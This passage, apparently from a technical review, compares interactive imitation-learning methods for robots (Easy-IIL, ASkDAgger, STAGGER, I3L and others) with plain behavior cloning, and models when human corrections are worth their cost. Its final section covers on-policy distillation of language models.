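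The assistant provides the remaining nine of ten initial demonstrations. The assistant and the learner then share control for four rounds of five attempts. As in DAgger, a weighted coin toss decides which of them acts, but each toss covers eight actions. The assistant gets control with probability 0.7 in the first round and 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, in the fourth. The learner may not act close to objects, where mistakes are most likely to ruin the attempt. The person watches throughout and takes over only when failure is near.

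*Easy-IIL* compares this arrangement with HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius. The share of actions taken by a human fell nine- to tenfold, while average success stayed within 4 percentage points. Ten people aged 20 to 27 did the two simulated tasks, and five of them also did the two tasks on a real robot arm. They rated their workload on the six NASA-TLX scales, which are averaged here into a score from 0 to 100.

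| Task | Best of the usual methods | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|
| Ball into a hoop (simulated) | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken into a saucepan, then the lid (simulated) | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Cup onto a holder (real) | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck into a cooker (real) | 81.7 | 38.3 |

The paper reports p < 0.01 for the reduction in workload. The test it uses can't produce a value below 0.03 from five people's ratings on a single task, so the figure for the real tasks must come from pooled or repeated ratings. Still, workload fell by more than half on all four tasks, which is a large effect.

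Under the usual methods, people produce the initial demonstrations themselves, but with Easy-IIL they mostly monitor a program that does this for them. In the two simulated tasks, the human supplied only 4.6% and 2.8% of the actions at this stage. Such monitoring is close to a vigilance task, and the study doesn't report how many failures the supervisors missed.

In simulation, keeping the learner away from objects raised its final success rate and reduced human takeovers. This also makes training safer. But the learner never fumbles a grasp during training, so nobody shows it how to recover from its own fumbles.

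The assistant had success rates of 91.7% and 88.9% on the simulated tasks. With 80 demonstrations and attempts instead of 30, the learner did better than the assistant, succeeding 97.8% and 94.4% of the time. A large vision-language-action model could not replace the assistant, because it succeeded only 59.4% and 47.8% of the time after fine-tuning on five demonstrations.

The assistant's design explains why all four tasks consist of picking up solid objects and putting them somewhere. It couldn't fold a crumpled towel, because the towel's shape differs from the one in the demonstration by more than a shift and a rotation. It couldn't insert a part into a socket by feel, because it replays positions and ignores forces. It moves in straight lines, which would be useless among trees. It would also struggle when the learner has knocked a cup into a corner where the recorded grasp no longer fits.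 This is a serious limitation, because the assistant is meant to teach recoveries, and a person has to demonstrate the ones it can't.

Other programs handle recoveries directly. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, AI coding agents wrote recipes for particular failures, with steps such as approaching, grasping and returning control to the policy. One recipe raised a task's score by about 0.1. Another, for hanging pictures, fixed its target failure but not the task as a whole.

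*Recova* (2026) combines agent-guided recovery with DAgger. When a robot was learning to draw a mahjong tile, a person took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Most of this drop probably came from a better policy, which finished one attempt by itself in the first round and six in the fourth. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations running at once, people were in control for about 6 of the combined 56 minutes (11%). Across the tasks tested, turning on the recovery programs after training raised average success from 77.5% to 87.5%.

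### Confirming a plan instead of steering

A supervisor can sometimes help without taking over. In *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows its plan on a screen when it is uncertain, for example by marking which bolt it plans to pick up and where it will insert it. If the plan is right, the person confirms it, the robot carries it out, and the computer stores it as a demonstration. If the plan is wrong, the person clicks on the correct positions. The person can also relabel the wrong plan with an instruction it would have fulfilled. For example, if the instruction was to insert the red bolt and the robot chose the green one, its plan becomes a correct example of inserting the green bolt.

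ASkDAgger can use a target for the share of failures that the robot should ask about, instead of a budget like ThriftyDAgger's. It uses recent answers to estimate how the chance of failure rises with the learner's uncertainty, then sets the level of uncertainty above which the robot asks so as to match the target. When Luijkx and colleagues tested this on recognising handwritten digits, the actual share stayed within one percentage point of every target from 10% to 90%.

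In the robot experiments, the learner also queried the human at random one time in five, because otherwise it would have no data on how often it fails when its confidence is high. These random queries continue even after it has mastered the task.

In simulated packing and sorting tasks, ASkDAgger matched or outperformed SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger with far fewer new demonstrations. It did clearly better with objects that the training instructions never mentioned, because some of the relabelled mistakes involved those objects. The teacher was a program that checked each plan by running it in the simulator and then resetting the scene, whereas a person has to judge the plan from a picture.

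A human operator did this with a real arm that inserted bolts into a model engine. In a 45-minute recording, the operator took an average of 3.7 seconds to confirm a plan, 7.0 seconds to give a new demonstration and 7.5 seconds to relabel. The robot's movements, computing and resets added about 33 seconds to each action, bringing the total to about 37 seconds for a confirmed plan and about 40 for a new demonstration. Confirming therefore saves little time for someone who has to wait beside the robot, but more for someone who can do other work in between.

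Relabelling can cancel the saving. An operator who relabels every wrong plan and also corrects it spends 7.0 + 7.5 = 14.5 seconds on each. If a share v of the plans is right, this takes less of the operator's time than always giving a new demonstration only when

3.7v + 14.5(1 − v) < 7.0,

which means that about 70% of the plans have to be right. The extra seconds do produce a second training example. Luijkx and colleagues also consider the case in which confirming, relabelling and demonstrating are equally tiring, and there ASkDAgger demands more total effort during training than any of the methods they compared it with.

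The approach reduces danger when the robot asks, because the person can reject a bad plan before the robot moves. With the 90% target that Luijkx and colleagues used in simulation, the robot would still carry out one in ten failing actions without asking. The approach also requires a robot that already has skills such as grasping and inserting and only needs to learn where to use them. It wouldn't work for direct steering, because a pilot can't approve ten commands a second.

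The main new risk is that people will confirm bad plans. People missed some of the errors of the poorly performing robot in Wang and colleagues' study even while watching them happen, and a planned error on a screen may be harder to spot. ASkDAgger would store each wrongly confirmed plan as a correct demonstration. Luijkx and colleagues did not run a study with participants, so nobody has measured how often this happens or how tiring the questions are.

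## When corrections are worth their cost

A team with a half-trained robot and one more hour of an operator's time can spend that hour on more demonstrations or on corrections. Corrections are the better choice only if they teach the robot enough more than demonstrations would to make up for the time the operator spends watching and for the corrections that turn out wrong. Theorists have worked out a good deal about how much corrections can teach, but mostly for experts who never get tired or make mistakes.

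### Recovery cost

Much of the theory depends on the recovery cost, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a run if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is the u in DAgger's linear bound. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total cost if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert takes every later action. Then

u = max [Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s))],

where the maximum is over all states and actions.

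Because u is a maximum, it is large if a wrong action at even one spot sends the drone into a trunk, however easy recovery is elsewhere. The real forest almost certainly had such spots, so the value of 5 in the earlier drone example fits a forest where mistakes are easier to recover from.

### The case for plain cloning

The classical argument for interaction is that cloning's error bound grows as T², while DAgger's grows as uT. Foster and colleagues show that the T² comes partly from how theorists counted errors.

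Suppose that in 1% of the pilot's flights a cloned policy disagrees with the pilot at all 600 steps, and that it agrees at every step of the rest. The error rate per step is ε = 0.01, so T²ε is 3,600, six times the maximum cost of a flight. But the policy and the pilot fly identically until their first disagreement, so only 1% of the policy's own flights go wrong. Each of those costs at most 600, so the average extra cost is at most 6.

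Foster and colleagues therefore count the runs that contain any disagreement, instead of counting steps. They train with the logarithmic loss, a penalty of −log p when the policy gives the expert's action a probability of p. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that the cloned policy falls short of the expert by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the range of the total reward in a run, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, this is about 140R/n, so 1,400 demonstrations would guarantee a shortfall of no more than a tenth of R.

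The length of the task affects cloning's bound only through R, whereas DAgger's bound is proportional to uT log|Π|/n. If every step can add a loss of 1, R equals T, and DAgger's guarantee improves on cloning's only if u is well below 1.

A better interactive algorithm wouldn't change this in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where mistakes are easy to recover from (u = 1). They prove that every method, interactive or not, can still fall short by at least a constant times T/n.

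The proofs assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that it uses the same rule at every step instead of learning a separate one for each. Nearly all practical learners meet the second condition. People also don't always act the same way in the same situation. For such experts, the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the shortfall can take four times as many. Interactive methods face the same limit.

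The experiments used behavior cloning to train a walking robot and a player of the Atari game BeamRider. Once rewards were on the same scale, neither fell further short of its expert as runs got longer. The shortfall did grow with length in a bracket-closing task, but longer strings there also needed a more complicated expert. Every learner had the same network design as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, which isn't guaranteed when a robot learns from a person.

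Foster and colleagues give an example that they call somewhat contrived. The expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can correct any first action. Cloning has to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can succeed by learning only the correction.

Two years later, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalized the point in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, which Foster co-wrote. A learner may be unable to predict which way a pilot will pass a tree but still able to represent how good each choice is. The paper proves that an interactive learner can then match the expert, and that without stronger assumptions no method using only demonstrations can do so efficiently. In simulated control tasks, its algorithm did better than both cloning and DAgger, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. But the guarantee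 requires more expert answers than any human supervisor could supply, because the number grows with the fifth power of the task's length and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16.

### Paying for each label

Foster and colleagues count whole runs, so labelling one state counts the same as labelling all T states in a run. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead, and by that measure interaction has the advantage in many more cases.

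Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for the right action there, and retrains at once. After N labels, its policy falls short of the expert by at most

uT (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N.

Let one such label cost C times as much as one step of a demonstration. The price of N labels then buys CN/T complete demonstrations, for which cloning's bound is roughly RT log|Π|/(CN). Apart from constants, STAGGER has the better guarantee if

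C < R/u.

For a one-minute drone flight with R = 600 and u = 5, a label could cost up to 120 times as much as a demonstrated step and still be worth collecting. If instead only crashes count and one wrong action can make a crash unavoidable, R and u are both 1, and demonstrations are the better choice as soon as labels cost more than demonstrated steps.

The advantage was smaller in practice. On four simulated walking robots with trained networks as experts, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. It saved more labels on the harder tasks, and Li and Zhang suggest that interaction could be worthwhile on one of them, Walker, even at C = 3.

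These experiments also don't count the robot's running time, and neither does the theory. A full run lasted 1,000 steps and produced one label. At the forest drone's ten commands a second, collecting 400 labels could take 11 hours, with somebody on hand in case the robot fell. The 400 labels for cloning came from less than half of one full run, so they gave the learner much less varied examples. A person would also have to label each state in isolation, without having felt how the robot was moving.

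Li and Zhang also make a good case for combining demonstrations with interactive labels. In their example, an expert walks along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal, and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits, so a cloned policy that ends up there hasn't learned the way out. STAGGER without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff before it learns to walk along the edge. Their combined method, WARM-STAGGER, learns this from demonstrations and needs only a few labels for the rest area.

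In this example, the combined method can match the expert at a small fraction of the cost of using either source alone. On the walking robots, where each label cost twice as much as a demonstrated step, the combined method beat using either source alone for a good range of splits between demonstrations and labels. This supports the usual practice of starting with demonstrations and correcting afterwards.

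### A break-even point for human corrections

The theory sets C to a constant and takes every label as correct. With people, neither holds.

If an operator steers for a share s of the session and watches for the rest, each corrected step takes 1/s steps of human time. Steering a quarter of the time therefore gives C = 4, not counting switching. Accidents raise C further. If each run has a 0.5% chance of a crash that takes as long to repair as 2,000 steps of work, repairs take an average of 10 steps per run, which adds 0.5 to C if a run contains 20 corrected steps.

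Now let v be the number of demonstrated steps that one correct correction is worth to the learner, and let q be the share of corrections that are wrong. Let d be the harm done by a wrong correction, relative to the good done by a right one. A correction is worth its cost if

v(1 − q − dq) > C.

The table gives the break-even value of v for C = 4.

| Share of corrections that are wrong | Wrong corrections are useless (d = 0) | Each wrong correction cancels a right one (d = 1) |
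|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 8.0 | Never worth it |

Independent random errors fall close to the middle column, while consistent errors, such as always steering too far, fall in the last column or beyond it. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had people supervise a simulated arm, 30.1% of the takeovers left the robot further from success. If the same share of corrections were wrong, each right one would have to be worth about 6 to 10 demonstrated steps.

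The value of v depends on the task and on what the robot already knows. In the object-retrieval experiment, which used a programmed teacher, a cloned policy did worse than one trained on the learner's states, even with more than four times as many labels, so v was above 4. Whether human corrections would have been worthwhile at C = 4 depends on how far v exceeded 4.

An operator can discard a failed demonstration and start again, but a correction has to work the first time because the robot's failure is hard to reproduce. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that an operator doing a precise insertion succeeded only about 40% of the time at the default control setting. With a setting that moved the robot less for each hand movement, more corrections succeeded and the operator needed fewer attempts. A better interface can therefore lower both q and C.

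### Comparisons with human operators

*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent comparison, tested eight tasks on three kinds of robot. The operator holds a pair of motorised arms that follow the robot's movements, and takes over by touching a grip. Starting from the same policy for each task, the researchers added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 attempts with corrections, collected in four rounds of 25 with retraining after each. They trained on the demonstrations and the takeovers and discarded the robot's own actions, as in HG-DAgger.

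Average success rose from 25.6% to 58.3% with the extra demonstrations and to 93.9% with the corrections. On the six tasks with physical robots, the policies trained on corrections succeeded in 142 of 150 tests, compared with 95 of 150 for those trained on demonstrations, a gap too large to be explained by chance in testing.

The comparison matches the number of attempts, not the hours, but the operator has to be present throughout each attempt with either method. The four household tasks took about 83 seconds each on average, so 100 attempts would take about 2.3 hours with either method if attempts with corrections last about as long as demonstrations. On that assumption, correcting gives clearly better results for about the same hours of attention and much less steering. This estimate leaves out the waiting and extra set-up for three more rounds of retraining. Ai and colleagues acknowledge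 that they measured only takeovers and have not yet measured total operator time.

In the two simulated tasks, one attempt with corrections was worth more than four extra demonstrations. After 25 attempts with corrections, success was 75.6% at picking up strawberries and 51.6% at fetching a radio from a fridge, compared with 55.6% and 30.4% after 100 extra demonstrations. But a person only decided when to take over, and a program carried out the corrections, so they contained few of the mistakes that human steering would add.

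*RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) found smaller differences with a two-armed robot, also at equal numbers of attempts. On an industrial picking task, cloning 36 demonstrations gave 66.7% success, and replacing 24 of them with attempts that included takeovers gave 77.7%. On a task of moving parts between places, with 20 attempts, success was 58.3% with demonstrations alone and 91.7% when attempts with takeovers were included. These percentages are consistent with 18 tests per policy for picking and 12 for moving parts, in which case the picking policies differed by two successful tests. Operators steered much less in the attempts with takeovers because they handed control back after fixing a mistake.

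In Wu and colleagues' simulated experiments, which used a trained policy as the expert, the benefit of corrections depended on the task. With 40 attempts at moving a can, cloning the expert's demonstrations and training with corrections both reached 93% success. With 20 attempts at a longer two-armed task, cloning reached 70% and training with corrections reached 97%.

Hu and colleagues come closer to comparing methods by time, because they set their budgets in frames or hours of data, though a frame count leaves out the time people spend watching the robot. On three tasks with real two-armed robots, corrections that first backed the robot out of a failing state improved the policy faster than HG-DAgger-style corrections or further demonstrations.

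None of these comparisons holds total human time constant, including watching, resets and retraining. Luijkx and colleagues argue that time is a better measure than the amount of data because set-up, movement and resetting take up so much of a session. Allshire and colleagues give enough detail about their box-folding work to add up the time spent watching, but they used the corrections on top of 10 hours of extra demonstrations, so it is unknown how well the corrections would have worked alone.

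### The cost changes from round to round

As the robot improves, the operator has less to do. Averaged over the eight tasks in Ai and colleagues' experiments, takeovers per attempt fell by 63% between the first and fourth rounds, the share of each attempt under human control fell by 70%, and the time under human control fell by 72%.

They also had three operators with different amounts of experience each train a robot to hang up a mug, in three rounds of 25 attempts. The published shares are cumulative, so the figure after round three includes round one. The last two columns estimate the shares for the later rounds alone, assuming all rounds contained equal amounts of recording.

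| Operator | Share under human control, round 1 | Cumulative share after round 3 | Estimated share in rounds 2 and 3 | Steps of attention per corrected step, round 1 → later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% | 9.7% | 6.2 → 10.4 |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% | 12.6% | 2.9 → 8.0 |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% | 13.9% | 6.1 → 7.2 |

The operators started far apart and ended fairly close together. Part of the fall may come from practice or from operators learning which odd movements they could let pass, but the large rise in autonomous success in the main experiments suggests that better policies account for much of it.

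The last column shows that as the share of steps under human control falls, an operator who has to keep watching steers less but watches more steps per correction. By the later rounds, the operator had to attend to 7 to 10 steps for each one corrected. If a fifth of the corrections were wrong and each wrong one cancelled a right one, a right correction would have to be worth between 12 and 17 demonstrated steps to break even.

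Late corrections may well be worth that much, because they come from the places where the robot still fails. When the robot boxed books, by round four people rarely had to take over as it picked up a book, but they still often had to as it gripped the basket with both hands. Most of a full demonstration would have covered things the robot could already do.

Returns diminish sooner on some tasks than on others. Success at picking up strawberries was 88.4% after both 50 and 75 attempts with corrections, and 92.8% after 100. Success with the fridge and radio rose by 8 to 21 points in every round after the first. A single batch of 100 attempts, without retraining in between, reached 89.2% and 80.0%. A team short of time might therefore have skipped the extra rounds for the strawberries but not for the fridge.

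The mug study can't show whether attention declines in long sessions. Each attempt took about 23 seconds, so each operator supervised only about half an hour of movement, spread over three rounds. In a longer session, q could rise along with C. Calling the operator only when needed would then save more than it does early in training, if the robot detects most of its own mistakes.

### When the expert is a model

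Some of these costs disappear in on-policy distillation, where a stronger language model (the teacher) scores the answers of a smaller one (the student). The teacher has no reaction time, doesn't get tired, and can score a finished answer in one pass. A wrong answer during training doesn't break anything. C is therefore low and nearly constant, which is close to the theory's assumption.

The labels can still be wrong. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a teacher can become unreliable after a student's error. *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by having teachers finish answers that students had begun, using problems from five sets of mathematics competitions. One teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 61.0% of the problems on its own, 28.9% when continuing from the first half of a student's answer, and 22.4%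 when continuing from the first nine tenths. A second teacher's score fell less, from 46.6% to 37.1% at the halfway point.

These figures don't prove that unfamiliar writing confuses the teacher. The student may instead have made a mistake that is hard to undo, or left too little room to recover. As Zhang and colleagues point out, testing this would also require the teacher to continue its own half-finished answers.

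Two related experiments narrow the explanation a little. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O²PD*, found the same decline in a teacher, but their student did better when the teacher had written more of the answer. A long opening therefore isn't harmful in itself. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline when teachers continue incorrect student answers. Its method therefore trains on the whole answer if the student got it right, and on only the early part if not.

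Unlike most human supervisors, a teacher model can practise taking over from a student thousands of times before it starts teaching. Like Ma and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues trained their teachers to reach correct answers from unfinished student work. This raised Qwen3-4B's success rate to 49.9% when it started from half-finished work, although it became 6.6 points worse at solving problems from the beginning. Even so, its student averaged 35.3%, compared with 31.5% for a student of the original teacher, and also did better than the student of a teacher trained for the same number of steps on whole problems.
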